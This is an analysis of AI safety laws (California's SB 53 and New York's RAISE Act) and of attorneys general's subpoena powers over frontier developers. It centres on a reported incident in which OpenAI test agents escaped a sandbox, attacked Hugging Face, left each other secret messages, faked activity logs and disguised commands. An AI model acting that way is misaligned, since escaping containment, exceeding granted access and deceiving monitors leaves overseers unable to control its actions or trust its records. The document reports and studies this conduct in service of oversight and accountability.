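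The two laws differ mainly in their deadlines and penalties:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| State office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same |
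| Summaries of internal-use assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the office agrees to |
| Unredacted information | Five years | Five years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Only large frontier developers can incur these penalties. For a company that barely qualifies, with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue, so its size is unlikely to be a strong deterrent. New York also bars a large developer from building or operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The statement covers the developer's main owners and a contact person for government inquiries, but not its testing.

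### What New York dropped

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The original RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025 as Senate Bill 6953-B, would have been far more useful to an investigator. It would have required large developers to record the specific tests and results they used to assess a model, in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the testing, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. The amended act contains no such duty.

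The original also entitled the attorney general to see a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. The amended version removed that right too. The developer must still keep the unredacted text, though for a shorter time, and the attorney general now needs a subpoena to get it if the developer refuses to share it. The maximum penalties fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

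The 72-hour deadline remains, but developers now send their incident reports to the new office in the Department of Financial Services instead of directly to the attorney general. The office must consider passing them on, along with the summaries about internal use. It can also adopt rules that require more reporting, including information about what happened after an incident, which could partly restore what the legislature removed.

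California's attorney general lost a similar role during drafting. The version of SB 53 that the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described in July would have had him run the incident reporting system, but the final act gave that job to the Office of Emergency Services. The office may send incident reports to other state agencies. Only staff with a specific need to know may see developers' summaries about internal use, and the act has no provision for sending those to other agencies. Attorney General Rob Bonta might therefore have to subpoena a developer for a summary that the office already has.

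### Who checks the developers

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting developers to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The act itself relies much more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the act has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

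Both acts let the state attorney general sue for penalties, and only the attorney general can do so under California's. Neither act mentions subpoenas, so each office has to use its general subpoena powers, which in California come from section 11180 of the Government Code. New York's office would probably cite section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which fits slightly less well because a single late incident report might not count as repeated illegal conduct. This gap might not defeat a subpoena, but the office would be safer citing a second possible violation.

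SB 53 helps the attorney general find out what to request. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to his office. A developer may not retaliate against them or silence them by contract. If an engineer tells the office which test went wrong and who wrote to whom about it, the office can draft a short, precise subpoena even if it previously had only a vague suspicion. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

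### How the duties strengthen a subpoena

An attorney general who subpoenas test results under consumer protection law has to explain how they relate to consumers. SB 53 largely removes that need because it makes the attorney general responsible for enforcing rules about how developers assess catastrophic risk. An investigation into whether a developer followed those rules is plainly within the office's authority.

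Relevance also becomes easier to show, because a large developer violates the act if it does not comply with its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before using it extensively in-house. The test results, their dates and the emails in which managers decided to go ahead are evidence of whether it kept that promise. New York's act may lead to more such promises, because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's requires it only to describe how it "approaches" each one.

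The developer also has less room to argue that the demand is vague or burdensome. An attorney general can ask for the unredacted version of a named document, and the developer can hardly object to the burden of finding a document it must keep by law. Investigators can even use the published justifications for the redactions to work out roughly what is missing. The right to redact applies only to publication, so it does not entitle the developer to withhold the same passages from a subpoena, though the developer can still object on ordinary trade-secret grounds. The developer will also have difficulty claiming work-product protection for a risk assessment that the framework required, because it would have had to prepare the assessment even if it expected no litigation.

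A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The state doesn't need to show that a customer believed the statement. If subpoenaed test results contradict a large developer's transparency report, the attorney general may already have most of the evidence needed to prove a violation.

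A developer that destroys the unredacted information within five years breaks the law, even if no investigation was expected. But the penalty provisions in both acts omit failure to keep records. They list only failures to publish or transmit a compliant document, prohibited statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the framework. An attorney general could argue that a redacted document is not "compliant" if the original no longer exists. In California, the attorney general could also sue over the missing records under the Unfair Competition Law.

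### Did OpenAI have to report the July incident?

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

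SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act define a critical safety incident in the same way, as any of the following:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that the model acquires in training), or changing or stealing them, if this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
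4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Nobody has reported a death or injury from the attack, or anything approaching $1 billion in damage, which rules out the first three categories. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but losing control is not enough under this definition. The legislature narrowed the definition fairly late. In September 2025, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that recent amendments had limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

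The remaining possibility is deception. The act excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstated the exclusion when it reported that the act "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, also thought that the exclusion arguably did not apply, but they doubted that the incident met the other requirements. In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and the attack had injured nobody and cost little, so it was hard to say that it demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

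The evidence of deception has become stronger since then. In late August, after Snow had testified, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation of the incident. According to Mission Local, the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. It is hard to see faking a log as anything other than deceiving whoever monitors it.

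The requirement about risk remains the best argument against a duty to report. It does not depend on actual harm, so the attack's limited damage doesn't settle whether the requirement was met. About 700 agents joined an unsupervised cyberattack on another company, and one could reasonably conclude that this made a much worse attack more likely. But under the act, the risk must be of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the public evidence does not connect this attack to harm on that scale. The duty also depends on whether the models had crossed the computing threshold. The state's conclusion was reasonable in early August but is more doubtful now.

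Even if the incident had been reportable, the state would not have learned much from the report. A report has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and say whether the incident involved internal use. It does not have to include the details that Arnold and Llerena say officials would want, such as how secure the sandbox was, how long OpenAI took to notice the escape and whether there had been earlier warnings.

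On August 24, a week before the legislative session ended, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed legislation under which the state will certify independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks (Governor of California, 2026, *Executive Order N-9-26*). On November 18, his office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. SB 53 also requires an annual review of its definitions of frontier models and developers, with the first due by January 1, 2027, but the required review does not include the definition of an incident.

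### Subpoenas about incidents that nobody had to report

The reporting duty covers what a developer must send to the state without being asked and does not limit what the state may request. Both acts provide that their duties are cumulative and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so a developer cannot use the narrow definition of an incident as a defence against a subpoena under another law. Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI cited only the state's consumer protection statute, and whether California considered the attack reportable does not matter under that statute.

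An attorney general can also use a subpoena to find out whether an incident was reportable. Only OpenAI has the logs and messages needed to determine whether the agents deceived the company and how dangerous that was. A developer that refused to produce its logs on the ground that the incident was not reportable would be making much the same argument that the Court rejected when the publishers made it in *Oklahoma Press*.

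Incidents below the threshold can still be evidence that a developer violated SB 53. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. If agents escape from a test and the developer had not taken the precautions its framework describes, the developer has violated the act, even if no one was hurt.

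A developer's best reply is that the legislature deliberately kept mandatory reporting narrow, and that an attorney general should not use subpoenas to widen it. This argument has some force against an open-ended instruction to keep disclosing new incidents, like the one in Alabama's subpoena, but it is much weaker against a demand for records of an attack that has already happened. Voluntary disclosure is not an adequate substitute for a subpoena. OpenAI restricted the outside researchers to an 18-day period from June 26, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem, which are the questions an attorney general would most want to ask.

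The narrow reporting duty still hampers investigators, because an attorney general has to learn of an incident before sending a subpoena about it. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident. By the time an attorney general learns of such an incident from the press, the developer may have routinely deleted the logs. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act would necessarily have required the developer to keep them.

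## What attorneys general could compel about model testing

An attorney general who asks in time can probably make a frontier developer hand over most of its existing records of a test, including those that embarrass the developer. The office probably cannot order the developer to run a new test, and would struggle to get a copy of the model. Statutes settle a few of these points, and the rest is inferred from cases about other industries, including salt, beer, service stations and social networks.

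OpenAI's July test gives an idea of the records an attorney general could request. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who studied the incident for METR and Redwood Research, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also received a copy of the improvised message board where the agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files. Their private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' raw reasoning over 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only thirty such quotations in the public version. An attorney general can therefore name records that are known to exist, which makes it hard to call a demand vague.

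The results below are predictions. They assume that the state has a sound reason to investigate and that the developer contests the demand.

| Material | Strongest objection | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Unredacted safety framework | It contains security details | Yes, perhaps for inspection only |
| Evaluation results | Trade secrets | Yes, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Full test logs | Volume and trade secrets | Yes, for a specific incident |
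| Records of an unreleased model | No consumer used it | Safety records yes, training methods probably not |
| Launch decisions and internal dissent | Legal advice runs through the discussion | Yes, without the advice |
| Names of staff who raised concerns | Exposure of employees, and no limit of time or subject | Only names linked to a particular test |
| Incident reviews led by lawyers | Privilege and work product | Facts yes, lawyers' analysis no |
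| Outside evaluators' reports | A confidentiality agreement | Yes |
| Dangerous test material | Theft or misuse | A description, or inspection at the developer's office |
| Model weights | Little value as evidence, great value to a thief | Preservation, but no copy |
| Access to run a model | No clear statutory power | No, unless the developer agrees or the state sues |

### Frameworks, results and logs

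The unredacted safety framework is the easiest of these to demand, because SB 53 requires large developers to keep whatever they redact for five years. A developer's best argument against producing it is that SB 53 omits a right of access included in an earlier California bill. That bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to give the attorney general access to their unredacted safety protocols. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it before the legislature took up SB 53, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts.

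The vetoed California bill would have given the attorney general these documents without any investigation. The veto does not remove the power to subpoena them during an investigation, though a developer could argue that the state considered giving the attorney general access and decided against it. Requiring developers to keep the originals would have little point if no official could ever see them.

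The security objection is stronger, because a framework has to cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft, which would help a thief. A judge could let investigators read that part at the developer's office without taking a copy.

Evaluation results are nearly as easy to get when the model is on sale, because they are evidence of what the company knew when it sold the model. Complete logs are harder to get, mainly because of their size. Many of the July transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If they averaged two million tokens each, the 1,300 transcripts contain about two billion words, enough to fill about 20,000 long books.

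Copying the logs would take OpenAI little work, because nobody would have to search employees' inboxes or check each page for legal advice. The state would have the harder job of reading them. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the reading, used about $400,000 worth of free OpenAI credits in six days, and found the agents' analysis often unreliable. The safeguards in OpenAI's model got in the way until the company let the team work without them. An attorney general would need similar help from somebody other than the company under investigation. It makes more sense to ask for an index first and then choose which logs to request.

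The July logs also create a problem of proof. Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 7% of the transcripts contain places where an agent disguised one command as another, although every case they found was small and easy to spot. The affidavit attached to the Office of the Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) requires someone to swear that OpenAI's documents are "authentic, genuine, and what they purport to be", and free of falsification. An employee could honestly swear that a transcript is the one OpenAI's systems recorded, but not that every command in it ran.

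### Unreleased models and internal disagreement

Consumer protection law is a weak basis for demanding records of a model that nobody could buy. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the model that mainly drove the attack as a research prototype "not intended for release", and its lawyers would surely cite that description in court. California has a better basis in SB 53, because some of the law's duties do not depend on a model's release.

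New York's version may cover less, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A prototype that a company trained and tested entirely elsewhere might fall outside the act, but the attorney general could still investigate whether the company's public statements about its testing were true.

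A judge would probably protect some records of the prototype more than others. OpenAI called some details of how it had trained and used the prototype intellectual property and removed them from the researchers' public report. A judge might protect those details until the state explained why a summary would not be enough, but would have much less reason to protect records of earlier tests in which the prototype had broken rules.

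An attorney general would probably most like to read emails about whether to release a model or run a risky test. SB 53 strengthens the case for demanding them, because they show whether a large developer followed its own framework. Developers may object that staff will stop writing frankly if the state can read their disagreements. They are probably right, but private companies have no equivalent of the privilege that protects government agencies' internal deliberations. A company can withhold messages that seek or give legal advice, but it can't withhold an argument between engineers just because a lawyer was copied.

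The same distinction applies when lawyers direct an incident review. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI's 37-page report left out the prompt its researchers gave the agents. OpenAI's report also contained no code and none of the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference. These are facts about the test, so OpenAI could not withhold them merely because a lawyer later reviewed them.

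California's civil procedure code protects a lawyer's notes of an interview with an engineer, because it shields writings that reflect a lawyer's impressions or conclusions "under any circumstances". An attorney general usually doesn't need those notes. For example, OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Investigators could ask for each of those signals, who received it and what that person did, without asking what any lawyer thought.

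### Dangerous files and model weights

Some test material is itself dangerous. A test of biological knowledge may include the correct answers, and a hacking test can produce working attacks on real software. California's attorney general can subpoena "tangible things" as well as papers, and so has a basis for demanding such material. But the state would then hold dangerous material that it would prefer no one had.

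Alabama's request about hacking tests covers files containing working attacks, but its standard instructions are badly suited to them. OpenAI is supposed to confirm that the files contain no computer viruses, then deliver them to Montgomery on discs or an external hard drive. It may black out only privileged passages. To judge whether a test was reckless, an investigator would usually need only a description of what the attack could do, or a day at the developer's office with an expert, rather than the attack itself.

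Model weights raise the same problem in an extreme form. Alabama's demand, read literally, already covers them. It seeks "all materials" relating to the prototype, and its definition of a document borrows from the federal rules of evidence, which include numbers set down in any form. But an investigator cannot read weights, so unless the state means to run the model, it will have trouble explaining what they would prove. If the weights were stolen, the thief could also run the model.

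Demanding that the developer keep the weights is much more reasonable. OpenAI told the researchers that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted access to it. If the company later deleted the prototype, nobody could check whether the model behaves as it appears to in the logs.

### Ordering a new test

The power to demand records does not obviously include the power to order experiments. The list of investigative powers in section 11181, as reproduced in Justia's *2007 California Government Code Article 2. Investigations And Hearings* (2007), does not mention testing. California's rules for lawsuits, however, let one side inspect, copy, test or sample the other's documents, things and electronic data, and New York's also include the word "test". A developer would argue that legislators would have used the same word if they had wanted investigators to be able to order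 tests.

The California attorney general's best counterargument relies on section 11188, which lets a court that enforces a subpoena issue any additional order "to aid the implementation" of its enforcement order. But an order to run a model would go further than one that helps investigators obtain records.

New York's investigative statutes probably lead to the same result, because running an experiment is not an obvious way to "take proof" or to give a sworn statement of facts.

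Companies have to write some new documents, such as answers to written questions. Massachusetts could demand lists of apps from Facebook, and New York asked Airbnb for a spreadsheet. In each case, though, the company was compiling information it already had, whereas a new test would produce information that nobody has yet.

The timestamps in the July logs show that this line can be hard to draw. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available, yet it retrieved exact times for twenty actions. The information evidently existed, so a demand for more of it would raise the ordinary question of how much time and computing power the company must use to comply. By contrast, finding out whether the prototype would attack Hugging Face again under better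 monitoring would require running it.

Documents alone may not explain why a model misbehaved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier examples. For a deeper inquiry, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. A subpoena could obtain the results if the developer had already done this work, but probably could not compel the developer to do it. Even the researchers OpenAI invited in could not query the prototype, which the company said was also unavailable to its own researchers.

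Attorneys general can get around this in other ways. If a model is on the market, their staff can use it themselves, as New York's investigator did when he searched Airbnb for suspicious listings. If it is unreleased, they can sue and then request testing in discovery. California Attorney General Rob Bonta can now try this in his case against OpenAI, although the judge would have to weigh the cost and the danger. They can also negotiate testing as part of a settlement. Amazon agreed to send California regular reports for a year in one settlement, and a developer could similarly agree to let an independent evaluator run a model and report to the state.

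### Three of Alabama's requests, redrafted

Knowles (2026) reports in *Katherine Robertson* that Alabama still had not received everything it wanted from OpenAI two days after the response deadline. Robertson, the attorney general's chief counsel, had signed the subpoena and said the state wanted OpenAI to tell it "here's what we did wrong, here's what didn't work". Sixteen sweeping requests are a slow way to get that information, though the aim is sensible.

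Suppose California and New York had issued three of these subpoenas. Both would have had good reason to investigate, since OpenAI had publicly admitted the break-in. California could have cited SB 53 and its Unfair Competition Law. New York could have relied on its consumer protection law, especially as Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York City, but not on the RAISE Act, which was not yet in force in July.

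California would also have needed to serve the subpoena differently. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reported that Alabama sent its subpoena by certified mail to OpenAI's general counsel. California requires service in the manner of a summons, so a certified letter to a company inside the state would probably not be enough without a signed acknowledgement. Rocklite avoided being held in contempt because of a similar mistake in service.

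**Request 2** covers all documents relating to the intrusion or to the testing that led to it. The subject is proper in both states, but the definitions make the request much broader. Each draft counts as a separate document, including each draft of a press statement, and the "July 2026 Intrusion" includes any other incident that month in which an OpenAI model entered a system without permission.

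A California judge would probably enforce most of this request unless OpenAI swore to specific facts about the burden. A New York judge could trim it under section 2304, but the Airbnb decision shows that one might reject it entirely. A version more likely to survive in both states would be:

> For May 1 to August 26, 2026, produce (a) the plans, prompts, network settings and approvals for the ExploitGym tests that began around July 7; (b) all alerts and staff messages about agents communicating with each other or reaching systems outside the test environment, and any response to them; and (c) a list of the surviving transcripts and logs, with the model, date and size of each, from which this office may choose up to 200 to receive in full.

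ExploitGym is the set of hacking problems OpenAI was using. The period starts in May because OpenAI's staff traced the events leading up to the attack to that month, and ends on the day the company published its report. The limit of 200 is arbitrary, but it gives the two sides a number to negotiate over.

**Request 7** asks for all materials relating to the pre-release model, which would include its weights, training data, code and every experiment run on it. Judges in both states would probably narrow the request, since much of this material is unrelated to OpenAI's public statements or its safety duties.

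The request is also too narrow in one respect. Wijk and colleagues found that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI has since released. Consumers actually use that model, so under a consumer protection law its records may matter more than the prototype's. A better request would cover both:

> For the prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, produce documents sufficient to show when OpenAI trained each model, how much computing power it used and who had access. Also produce all test results from before July 7, 2026, on each model's tendency to evade restrictions, cheat on tests or enter systems without permission, and all records of decisions to reduce its safeguards for the July tests. Preserve the weights and training data, but do not produce them.

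The phrase "documents sufficient to show" lets the company produce a few documents instead of searching for every relevant one. The figure for computing power would help California's attorney general determine whether SB 53 covered the prototype, but New York's attorney general could omit it from the request.

Request 8 asks OpenAI to identify everyone who has raised any concern about the safety or security of any model testing. Conscientious engineers might raise such concerns every week, so the list could include most of the company's safety staff. Alabama's definition of "identify" also requires each person's home or business address, telephone number and email address.

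The state has a legitimate purpose in asking for a list of employees who complained, because they may be its best witnesses. But to compile the list, the company would have to find out who they are, which is what a worried employee fears most. In California, the request would also conflict with the purpose of SB 53's whistleblower rules. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must give safety staff a way to report dangers and violations anonymously. The company may therefore not know some of the names, and it should not try to find them out.

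Those rules also create better records to ask for. The developer must share the reports and its responses to them with its officers and directors at least every three months, though it may withhold a report from any officer or director the report accuses. An attorney general who subpoenas what the board received can learn what the company's leaders knew without asking who complained.

New York has a smaller problem with form. Request 8 is a written question, while section 63(12) speaks of taking proof and issuing subpoenas. An office relying on that section would be safer requesting documents or calling a witness. A redrafted request could follow the settlement with Airbnb, in which New York received coded data first and asked for particular names later:

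> Produce all written concerns that employees or contractors raised between May 1 and July 21, 2026, about the isolation, monitoring or safeguards of the ExploitGym tests. Replace each author's name with a code and a job title. This office may later request particular names. Do not try to identify anyone who used an anonymous channel.

The narrower versions would probably miss incidents unknown outside OpenAI that Alabama's wording could uncover. An investigator can partly make up for this by using the first documents to justify a second subpoena. New York's highest court expected investigations to develop this way when it quashed the demand to the moving company.

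### Outside evaluators and government testers

A developer cannot keep an evaluator's report from an attorney general merely because they agreed to keep it secret. The state is not a party to the agreement, and if such agreements bound it, any two companies could avoid an investigation by signing one. OpenAI's arrangement with METR and Redwood let it remove non-public information from the published report, but the arrangement governed only publication and did not limit what a court can order. At most, such a contract may require one party to warn the other about a subpoena so the other has time to object.

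An attorney general could also subpoena the evaluator. METR would have drafts and notes, though its researchers worked on OpenAI's premises and most of the transcripts probably stayed there. If the developer claims that the evaluator was helping its lawyers, whether the claim succeeds depends on why the developer hired the evaluator. OpenAI has said it engaged the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its findings and help reduce future risks. Those are largely business purposes, and similar public statements hurt Facebook's claim in California.

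The better argument for restraint is about policy. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators affected some of their editing decisions. Subpoenas for everything an evaluator wrote would discourage developers further, and the law does little to offset this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version of the RAISE Act that required an annual independent audit, but the amended act has no such requirement. A developer worried about subpoenas can therefore commission fewer reports. An attorney general would do well to start with the final report and its data and not demand the evaluator's drafts.

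Contracts with the federal government are harder to overcome. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so a developer might be able to leave a federal agency's test results out of its transparency report if the contract barred their publication. However, that exception limits the duties in SB 53 and does not mention subpoenas under section 11180. To resist such a subpoena, the developer would need protection from federal law itself. That protection is clearest for classified results, because disclosing them without authorisation is a federal crime that no state can excuse. For unclassified results, the agency could ask a court to protect its interests, but the outcome would be uncertain.

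A state usually cannot compel a foreign government's testing body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, to hand over its findings, because foreign governments generally have immunity in American courts. That immunity does not cover the developer's own copy. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted in 1987 that a foreign law against disclosure does not by itself stop an American court from ordering it, although judges should consider the foreign government's interests. A confidentiality clause in a testing contract would presumably carry less weight than such a law.

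### Employees who want to talk

SB 53 protects safety staff who report to the attorney general, which gives the office a way to learn about a test without a subpoena. An employee who sues over being punished for a report must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway.

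The protection has gaps. A recruiter who overheard something would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and an outside contractor might not count as an employee. The information also has to concern catastrophic risk or a violation of the act, and a test that was merely careless may involve neither.

A subpoena can help people in these gaps. Someone who signed a nondisclosure agreement may be afraid to volunteer information, but has a much better defence against a breach claim if they answered questions under a court order. An attorney general who knows of a willing witness can therefore subpoena that person directly, without having to make the company identify everyone who complained.

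### After the documents arrive

A California official who leaks subpoenaed business information commits a misdemeanor and loses the right to act in any official capacity in the department, according to Public.Law's *Government Code section 11183*. New York's antitrust law and Martin Act have a similar rule for officials who take part in an inquiry, but the attorney general can authorise disclosure.

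Public-records laws let anyone request documents that a state agency holds. SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports, their assessments of risk from internal use, and whistleblower reports from their safety staff. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use, and any report that New York's new AI office passes to another agency. Neither law's exemptions mention documents that an attorney general obtains by subpoena, so a developer has to rely on more general rules to keep those confidential.

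California's public-records law exempts the attorney general's investigative files. The state can also claim a privilege for information that an official received in confidence. If a state statute forbids disclosure, the privilege applies without any weighing of the public interest (Justia, *2011 California Code, Evidence Code, Section 1040*, 2011). Section 11183 is probably such a statute. This could matter if private plaintiffs suing OpenAI tried to get the company's documents from the attorney general.

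New York exempts records compiled for law enforcement from public disclosure if releasing them would interfere with an investigation, but this protection weakens once the investigation ends. A developer would then depend mainly on the exemption for trade secrets. For dangerous material, it would depend on a separate exemption for records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety.

States often share what they receive. California may give subpoenaed material to prosecutors in other states and to the federal government if they are responsible for investigating the same suspected violation and agree to keep it confidential. This could spare OpenAI from producing much of the same material repeatedly. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), states had already told the company to preserve much of what Alabama later demanded, so the other states that signed it could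 easily send similar subpoenas. But each additional copy increases the risk of a leak, and California would have trouble punishing an official in another state who broke the confidentiality agreement.

State offices have made serious mistakes with confidential files. In the donor case that California lost at the Supreme Court in 2021, the evidence showed that the attorney general's office had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 confidential donor forms on its website. An expert witness could open hundreds of thousands of other confidential documents by changing one digit in a web address. Few people would have wanted most of those files, but a working cyberattack or a frontier model's weights would attract criminals and foreign intelligence services.

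A developer cannot refuse a subpoena just because the state might be hacked, but it can cite this history when negotiating how to deliver the records. Investigators could read the most sensitive records at the developer's office, as METR's researchers did for six days, and take away only their notes. For the rest, the developer should ask for encrypted delivery, a list of the people who may open the files, and a promise like the one Exxon obtained from New York to return or destroy confidential documents when the investigation ends.
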